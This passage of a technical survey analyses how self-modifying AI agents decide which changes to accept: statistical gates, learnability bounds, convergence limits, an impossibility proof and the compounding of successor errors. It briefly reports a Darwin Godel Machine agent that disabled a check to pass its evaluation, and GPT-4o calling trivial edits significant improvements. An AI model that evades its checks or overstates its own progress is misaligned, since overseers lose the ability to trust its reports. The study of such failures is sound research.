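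The experiments tested the gate on agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows. Two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, each used with two language models, gave six settings, and each setting had five runs of 30 rounds. The system used 200 examples for validation, and 300 others were used to measure the true effect of each change. PACE is a gate that controls the error of each change separately. "Greedy" accepts any change that raises the validation score.

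| Average over six settings | Gain in points | Accepted changes that did not improve | Improving changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| SGM with Hoeffding's inequality | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The greedy gate gained almost as much as TRUST and finished ahead in two of the six settings, although nearly half of its accepted changes did not help. Many of these changes may have been harmless, because with only 300 examples a change with no true effect can easily appear slightly harmful. The clearest benefit of TRUST was stability. Its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 points for the greedy gate.

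These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The experiments used a tolerance of 10 points and a budget of 30%, so ten accepted changes could each lose 9 points without any of them counting as a mistake. Wu and colleagues warn that any rule that tolerates small losses can let them accumulate. A gate can limit this by also comparing each candidate with an older approved version.

### Whether the successor can still learn

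These tests measure only present performance, so a change can pass them and still destroy learnability. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a strict form of preserved learnability. A family of predictors is *distribution-free learnable* if some number of examples, whatever process generates them, is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor almost as good as the best in the family.

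For yes-or-no predictions, whether a good fit is evidence about new cases depends on the *VC dimension* of the family of rules. This is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least *k*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". If the VC dimension is infinite, the family can fit arbitrarily large sets of examples whatever their labels, so a good fit is no evidence about new cases.

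Wang and colleagues divide what an agent can change into five axes.

| Axis | Example of a change | Effect on learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Adding new features | Can enlarge the family directly |
| Architecture | Rewiring a network or adding a planner | Matters only through the family it produces |
| Algorithm | Switching optimizer | Cannot rescue a family with infinite VC dimension |
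| Substrate | Moving to another machine | None between equivalent computers, but losing memory can destroy learnability |
| Metacognition | Revising the rule for accepting changes | Can keep the agent within a smaller family |

The substrate can affect which rules are learnable, even in a simple family. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot store an arbitrarily large *k*, so it cannot learn all the threshold rules that an ordinary computer can.

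Their main theorem is that the union of all the families the agent could reach through its own changes is distribution-free learnable if and only if the union's VC dimension is finite. If it is finite, the agent is in effect always choosing from one large fixed family, and standard theory gives a number of training examples that is enough. If it is infinite, then for any number of training examples there is a much larger set of examples that the union can label in every possible way, so the labels already seen do not constrain the rest.

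The first version of the paper bounded each family separately, which is not enough. Suppose an agent can switch to any lookup table but holds only one at a time. Each family then contains a single predictor and has a VC dimension of 0, but the agent can fit any data by choosing the table after seeing the data.

Strictly speaking, any agent whose code length is limited meets the condition. A frozen model with a deterministic scaffold of at most 80,000 bits has fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰¹ possible versions, so the VC dimension of the set of versions is at most 80,000. The guarantee's practical value depends on how this capacity compares with the amount of data.

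### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. Before seeing the validation data, the designer fixes a family *G* with VC dimension at most *K*. The system accepts a change only if the new family lies within *G* and

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

where τ is the required improvement. With *n* validation examples, ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), up to a constant. (This ε is a margin for measurement error, not the tolerance in TRUST.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every predictor in *G* is within ε of its true error. The new predictor may look too good by ε and the old one too bad by ε, so subtracting 2ε leaves a true improvement of at least τ.

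Since the bound covers every predictor in *G* at once, the system can reuse the same validation set without an error budget. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in *G* has 10% error and τ is 1 point, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

The rule needs a lot of data. If the constant is 1, a family with K = 100 and 10,000 validation examples has an ε of about 10 points, so the rule accepts a change only if its validation score is more than 20 points better. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about a million examples, or about 800 million for the 80,000-bit scaffold.

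The first version of the paper included small numerical experiments. The two-gate system accepted a few early changes and then stopped, and it had a lower test loss than systems that kept enlarging their families. The revised version omits the experiments and adds that the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot weaken the gate.

Large neural networks can fit random labels, so their capacity is very high, yet they often generalize well. Exceeding a capacity limit is therefore poor evidence that a system will fail. Wang and colleagues accept this objection and say their theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. They attribute the success of large networks to favourable biases in training and to regularities in the data. They argue that a self-modifying system can keep enlarging its family on limited evidence until no worst-case guarantee remains.

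The reply is correct about guarantees, but it does not show that a capacity limit is a good way to decide which changes to accept in practice. The limit can miss a change that removes a useful bias without enlarging the model family, and it might reject a larger network, which often learns better. Fresh test data would reveal a successor that generalizes badly, whatever its capacity.

Testing on fresh data would not detect a successor that performs well but has become worse at learning. Neural networks can lose their ability to learn from new data after long training (*loss of plasticity*). *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* proposes measuring how strongly a system responds to a batch of corrections. A gate could give a copy of the successor a fixed batch of new examples, then test whether it improves on related cases. This would measure learnability more directly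 than VC dimension, but each observation would require a separate learning run.

### Gates that reject enabling changes

The statistical gates compare the candidate and the incumbent as they are now, whereas the original Gödel machine compares two futures. By the gates' standard, an enabling change such as B, which lowers the score by 1 point at first, is harmful. More data makes a gate that requires improvement more likely to reject it.

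A gate with a tolerance of 2 points could accept B. But distinguishing a 1-point loss from a 2-point loss takes about 31,000 tasks per agent. The same gate would also accept twenty changes in a row that each lost 1 point and enabled no later improvements.

A better option is to test changes in blocks. The theorem behind the Statistical Gödel Machine does not restrict how the proposer produces a candidate, so the proposer can make several changes to a copy and submit only the result. B and two good follow-up changes raise the score from 40 to 55. Detecting that gain takes only about 130 tasks per agent at the 5% level, and the block uses one share of the error budget instead of three.

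But the gate doesn't help choose the changes within a block. There are far too many possible blocks to test, so the proposer needs some other reason to begin with B rather than one of the many changes that only make the agent worse. An accepted block may also contain a harmful change if the other changes more than make up for it. And if an enabling change improves the agent only at the tenth step, a block of three will fail, which is the short-horizon problem again.

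An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's handles some of this better, because the search can explore B's descendants and still return to another branch if they perform poorly. The statistical gate then only needs to test the agent that the system proposes to use. The search can tolerate many errors, because adding a bad agent to the archive wastes effort but doesn't replace the agent in use. The final test needs fresh tasks, because selection favours agents that scored well by luck.

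Blocks and archives both certify the agent at the end of a path, not the changes along the way. That is enough if only the final agent matters and the old one remains available. It does not help with changes the system cannot undo, and it does not show which of two improvers is better to build on.

To answer that last question, the gate would have to measure the gains from later changes, as imp@50 does. Each complete run of an improver would then provide only one observation, and detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two improvers takes about 50 runs of each. If each run cost $22,000, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment did, the roughly 100 runs needed for one decision would cost $2.2 million.

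## Where repeated self-modification converges, and what limits it

Experiments alone will rarely show where a long series of changes is heading, because comparing two improvers by what they eventually produce could cost millions of dollars. Part of the answer can be worked out mathematically in advance. Here, a change is "sound" if the series it belongs to converges, but researchers use "converges" for at least four different outcomes.

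| What converges | Meaning | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The score | It approaches a limit | The limit may be far below the best possible score |
| The program | After some point it never changes again | It may have stopped too early |
| The learning procedure | It approaches the best one for the given tasks and resources | It may be poor for other tasks |
| The errors | The loss compared with the best choice stays below a fixed amount | That amount may be large |

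Whether a program stops changing itself can have little to do with its quality. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, six language models rewrote their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In each round, a model could test new drafts on itself, adopt one, or declare itself finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, within 10 rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs.

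One GPT-4o run went on for 101 rounds without finishing. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new each round. Many edits only swapped adjectives or headings, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded", but GPT-4o described them as significant improvements.

Claude Opus had better grounds for stopping than GPT-4o had for continuing. It ran about 14 test conversations per round and rejected 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o ran about 3 and rejected 4%. But Claude Opus wrote and judged its own tests, so it would also have stopped if those tests had missed a fault. The instructions also mattered, as models with no assigned goal finished in 15 of 18 runs, compared with 7 of 18 for models told to create a better version of themselves.

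### A score can settle below the best

Suppose a gate accepts a change only if it truly raises a score that cannot exceed 100. The score never falls and cannot pass 100, so it must approach some limit. That limit may be lower than the best score the system could have reached.

The coding agent from the earlier example starts at 40. Such a gate rejects change B, which would lower the score to 39 before two later changes raised it to 55. Suppose the agent then finds only small repairs, which add 5 points, 2.5 points, 1.25 points and so on. Its score converges to 50, although the program never stops changing. The agent never reaches the program that scores 55, which was three changes away from the start.

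The score would approach the best value if, whenever it fell short, the search had at least a fixed positive chance of finding a single change that closed at least a fixed fraction of the gap. Enabling changes violate this condition, because the search may have to accept a lower score before it can reach a higher one. The proofs for gradient-based meta-learning have a similar limitation, since they guarantee only a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

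### When each gain is r times the last

A simple model shows how the gains from a long series add up. Let the first change add *g*, and let each later change add *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* changes the total gain is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

or *ng* if *r* is exactly 1. With g = 5, the totals are:

| Changes | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8 | 25 | 37.2 |
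| 10 | 22.3 | 50 | 129.8 |
| 20 | 24.7 | 100 | 933.4 |
| Without end | 25 | No limit | No limit |

If *r* is below 1, the total gain from even an endless series of modifications is only *g*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 1, the total grows steadily, and if *r* is above 1, its growth accelerates.

The value of *r* depends on the scale. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. Each gain in percentage points is half the last, so *r* is 0.5. But if progress is measured in halvings of the failure rate, the gains are equal and *r* is 1. On any score with a maximum, *r* cannot stay at 1 or above forever, so shrinking gains on a benchmark are weak evidence that the underlying ability is levelling off.

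The model also describes gains per change and leaves out how long each change takes. If *r* is 1.2 but each change takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, the total still grows without limit, but more and more slowly over time. If *r* is 0.8 and each change takes half as long as the last, the system makes changes faster and faster, but its total gain never exceeds 25.

Two opposing effects largely determine *r*. A system uses up the easy improvements first, which lowers *r*, while a better improver gets more out of those that remain, which raises it. Suppose each change makes the improver 10% more productive, but the remaining improvements yield 15% less at the same level of skill. Then *r* is 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935, and with g = 5 the total can never exceed about 77, even though the system gets better at improving itself each time. If each change made the improver 20% more productive, *r*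 would be 1.02 and the total would have no limit. A test showing that the improver has become more productive therefore does not establish acceleration unless the gain in productivity outweighs the fall in yield.

Outside resources can also raise *r* for a while. A company that doubles its computing power with every model might observe an *r* above 1 that falls below 1 once its spending stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count an acceleration as self-sustaining only if it needs no growth in outside inputs. This is a much stricter condition than feedback alone, which many technologies have.

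How far it would fall depends partly on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an economic study with conflicting results. In the study's basic model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so more research effort can keep progress going on the same machines. In a version that accounts for the size of the largest training runs, they are complements, so a lack of machines would hold up extra researchers. The survey treats this as the main open question about whether recursive self-improvement is feasible.

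Since *r* can change as easy improvements run out or resources grow, a few rising gains say little about the hundredth.

### Fixed ceilings and growing sets of changes

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, drop the assumption of a constant *r*. Let V be the quality of an agent's work, let B be a value that V cannot exceed, and let ηₜ be a positive amount by which round *t* raises expected quality. The gains have to fit into the room that was available at the start:

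η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(start)

If quality has a fixed ceiling *B*, the gains from successive rounds of self-modification must shrink towards zero. If every round instead gained at least some fixed amount *c* > 0, quality would eventually pass any ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this a *stationarity dichotomy*. On their interpretation, improvement saturates if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can escape saturation only if that set keeps growing.

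The mathematics is correct, but convergence follows from the ceiling on quality, not from the set of available changes. If quality is the number of questions an agent can answer immediately, an agent whose only kind of change is to store one more answer can keep improving forever. An agent that keeps inventing new kinds of change still cannot push a success rate past 100%. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed maximum on quality is the hardest assumption to defend.

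One case falls between the two halves of the dichotomy. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The total takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10, so in practice this would look like levelling off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that a system whose gains shrink levels off even if its set of changes expands, but this is true only if the gains shrink fast enough.

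They are mainly concerned with agents whose language models are frozen. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can make new changes possible, but that the frozen weights still set a final limit. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and later use it to check repairs that it could not check before. The agent would eventually stop improving, but it could improve a great deal first. An auditor who looks for new risks only when the weights change would miss that improvement. Neither assumption has been proved, and nobody knows how high the final limit is for a current model.

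They also prove that picking the best answer from several agents reaches the best single agent's ceiling but cannot exceed it. That ceiling is the highest quality an agent can achieve on any piece of work, so picking the best answer can still increase the share of tasks solved. If two agents solve different halves of a benchmark, choosing the better answer to each task would raise the score from 50% to 100%. The benefit depends on whether the agents fail on different tasks. In an experiment with 30 agents built on one family of models, all of them failed some of the same tasks.

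The same experiment measured how gains shrink. Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet had four rounds to repair each of 55 faults from SWE-bench Lite. After the first round, the average gain in the share of tests passed was:

| Model | 2nd round | 3rd round | 4th round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

Sonnet's gains correspond to an *r* of about 0.43 both times, while Haiku's *r* rises from 0.37 to 0.92. But solved tasks count as zero gain in later rounds, and the remaining tasks are harder, so the averages would fall even without a ceiling. The agents were also revising repairs to other software, not changing how they learn or make changes, so the results provide little evidence about recursive self-improvement.

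Records of real programming have a similar limitation. The amount of code changed usually fell from one saved version to the next, both in 401 sessions where people worked with AI and in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that their data cannot show why work levels off. They propose, but have not run, an experiment that keeps the model fixed and adds abilities to its scaffold one at a time, from no tools to writing tools that it can keep. Their hypothesis would fail if the new abilities did not increase the share of tasks that an agent can solve given many attempts.

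The ceiling applies to every practical system that measures progress by a bounded benchmark. For abilities with no known maximum, the theorem gives a condition for continued growth but does not predict whether a system will meet it.

### No gate is right about every program

A growing set of changes is useful only if the gate accepts the good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if programs may run for any length of time, no automatic gate can be both *reliable* (never accepting a change that is not an improvement) and *complete* (never rejecting one that is).

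Their proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate sees a current program *p* and a candidate *q*, and it must always reach a decision. Let *p* be a program that prints 0, so that its score is 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own source code, so one can write a candidate *q* that does the following:

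1. It runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*).
2. If the gate accepts *q*, it prints 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, it prints 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, *q* scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. Every gate is therefore wrong about some candidate. The same argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

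A weaker requirement is that a search return one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any. Moser and colleagues prove that no search can meet it, because the list can contain a proposal that checks whether the search picked it and behaves accordingly. A gate that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every pair is also impossible, because an ordinary program could replace it by working through all the possible tosses and taking the more common verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct but does not remove it.

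Reliability and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is reliable and one that accepts everything is complete. A Gödel machine with true axioms is reliable, but it must miss infinitely many improvements. To prove that *q* is better than *p*, it has to prove that *p* will never print 1, and *p* may run forever without printing 1 even though no proof of this exists.

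The theorem is consistent with the statistical guarantees described earlier, which limit how often a gate accepts bad changes but do not ensure that it accepts every good one. The gates also measure success on tasks that end, whereas the theorem requires programs that can run longer than any limit the gate sets in advance.

Both guarantees hold again under such limits. Moser and colleagues give each program *T* steps, consider at most *B* proposals and limit the time for producing each one. A search can then run everything and return a proposal that scores higher within the limits, if there is one. The trick in the proof no longer works because *q* would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than *T* steps, so *q* would run out of time and score 0.

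But the guarantee now covers only the score measured under the time limit. Suppose a program solves all ten tasks in a benchmark, but exceeds the time limit on each. Its measured score is 0, although its true score is 10. Suppose each update then makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another.

| Updates | Solved within the limit | Solved with enough time |
|---|---|---|
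| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is perfect for the limited score accepts all five updates, and the program loses half its true ability. This happens without self-reference or an adversary. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast such losses can grow when the system adapts to the schedule of long evaluations.

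The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result, and Moser and colleagues say it allows useful gates in restricted settings. It does not cover gates that consult people. A gate may also be right about every candidate that a particular system proposes. The loss of true score is a practical problem because real benchmarks have time limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled a check got past its evaluation by exploiting an ordinary fault that no theorem made unavoidable.

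### Abilities that rewriting cannot add

Even with a perfect gate, a system cannot learn to solve every problem by changing itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) defines a layer as the class of all yes-or-no problems that programs can solve with access to some resource A, such as a database, given unlimited time and memory. Its theorem states that if a system revises itself by computable steps and uses no resource except A, every problem it learns to solve was already in that layer.

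One unchanging program with access to A can simulate the whole process, including every rewrite of the system's solver, its tests and its improver, so it can solve any problem the process can solve, however many levels of self-improvement the process contains. In particular, neither the simulator nor the process can decide, for every program that uses A, whether that program will eventually stop.

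A system that also consults a teacher stays in the layer of A and the teacher combined. A finite store of the teacher's answers cannot by itself take the system out of the layer of A, because a programmer could have written those answers into a program from the start.

We can infer almost nothing from this about how useful the improvements can be. Lu's example is a system that stores more and more answers, so it responds quickly to an ever larger range of questions without leaving its layer. Ordinary computers already belong to a layer that contains every problem any computer program can solve. Time, memory or a poor search method usually limits a practical system.

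In one of Lu's experiments, a program had to learn an unknown rule about 12 binary features by choosing examples and asking a teacher for the answers, and it could revise how it chose them. After the common kinds of example changed, the revised method had established the answers for 49.7% of inputs, averaged over the course of the questioning, compared with 9.4% for the unrevised method. A standard greedy method reached 53.2%, the highest figure possible in this setting, in about a ninth of the computing time. Self-revision helped a lot but did not converge to the best method, even though that method was simple.

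Lu's theory also shows that a system can converge without being able to tell that it has. Suppose a system has to say whether a given program will ever stop. It answers "no" while it runs the program, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. For every program, the answer changes at most once and ends up correct. Yet no general procedure can tell when an answer is final, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. A system that stops after several rounds without progress may often be right that it has converged, but no such rule is right for every series that converges.

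Missing information is a more practical limit. If two situations look identical to a system but require different answers, no rewrite can make it answer correctly in both. Suppose a person privately prefers one of two goals, and nothing the system can observe depends on which. The system cannot work out the preference by improving itself, but a single truthful message would reveal it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a related argument by Hector Zenil that language models trained on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they receive a lasting stream of outside signals or build symbolic models. Systems that test their code against real tasks receive such signals, so this limit applies mainly to systems that judge themselves without any outside check.

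### How small errors of judgement can grow

The computability results allow a system unlimited time, and the theorem by Everitt and colleagues about realistic agents assumes perfect choices. Tětek and colleagues use the same model of self-modification but let the agent choose slightly worse than optimally. An *ε-optimizer* is an agent whose expected total discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. As before, utility *n* steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, and the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ).

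Now suppose the agent installs a successor that will behave badly from step *t* onwards and lose an amount δ, as measured at that step. From the agent's starting point, the loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ. If that is no more than ε, the choice still falls within the agent's margin of error. The worst possible loss at step *t* is therefore

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can lose almost this much. The formula follows the compounding model, with losses in place of gains and *r* = 1/γ.

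With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most the agent can expect is 10. The worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. Making the agent ten times more accurate at the start delays this by only 22 steps. If ε is 0, the worst-case loss is 0 at every step, which recovers the result of Everitt and colleagues for perfectly rational agents.

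Other kinds of error do not grow in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step, its worst-case loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, at every step. If instead its beliefs about what it will observe next are off by a probability of up to 0.01, the bound is about 1.65 at every step. These losses are larger at first, although the three kinds of error are not directly comparable because they have different units. The losses stay constant because the agent continues to choose perfectly by its own slightly mistaken standards and has no reason to install a successor that does worse by them.

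The contrast with an agent that cannot modify itself depends on what the margin of error covers. Tětek and colleagues assume that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice in every situation it meets. A self-modifying agent has this guarantee for its first policy but not for the policies that replace it.

The result describes the worst case. It assumes that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. An agent whose errors were random, rather than arranged to do the most damage, might lose much less. Even in the worst case, the agent never loses more than ε of the discounted total, because the damage comes when utility is heavily discounted. That loss is small if people care about the discounted total. The problem arises when designers care about the distant future but use discounting to keep the agent's calculations manageable.

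Many practical systems are in that position, since they judge changes over a short horizon and people use the results for much longer. Tětek and colleagues did not test real agents, so it is unknown whether these systems' losses grow exponentially. The paper's definitions suggest a safeguard: if every successor is within ε of the best choice in the situation it actually faces, the loss never exceeds ε. Someone would have to recheck this after each change, with the same weight on the future as at the start, and could not leave the check to a successor whose judgement may already have deteriorated.
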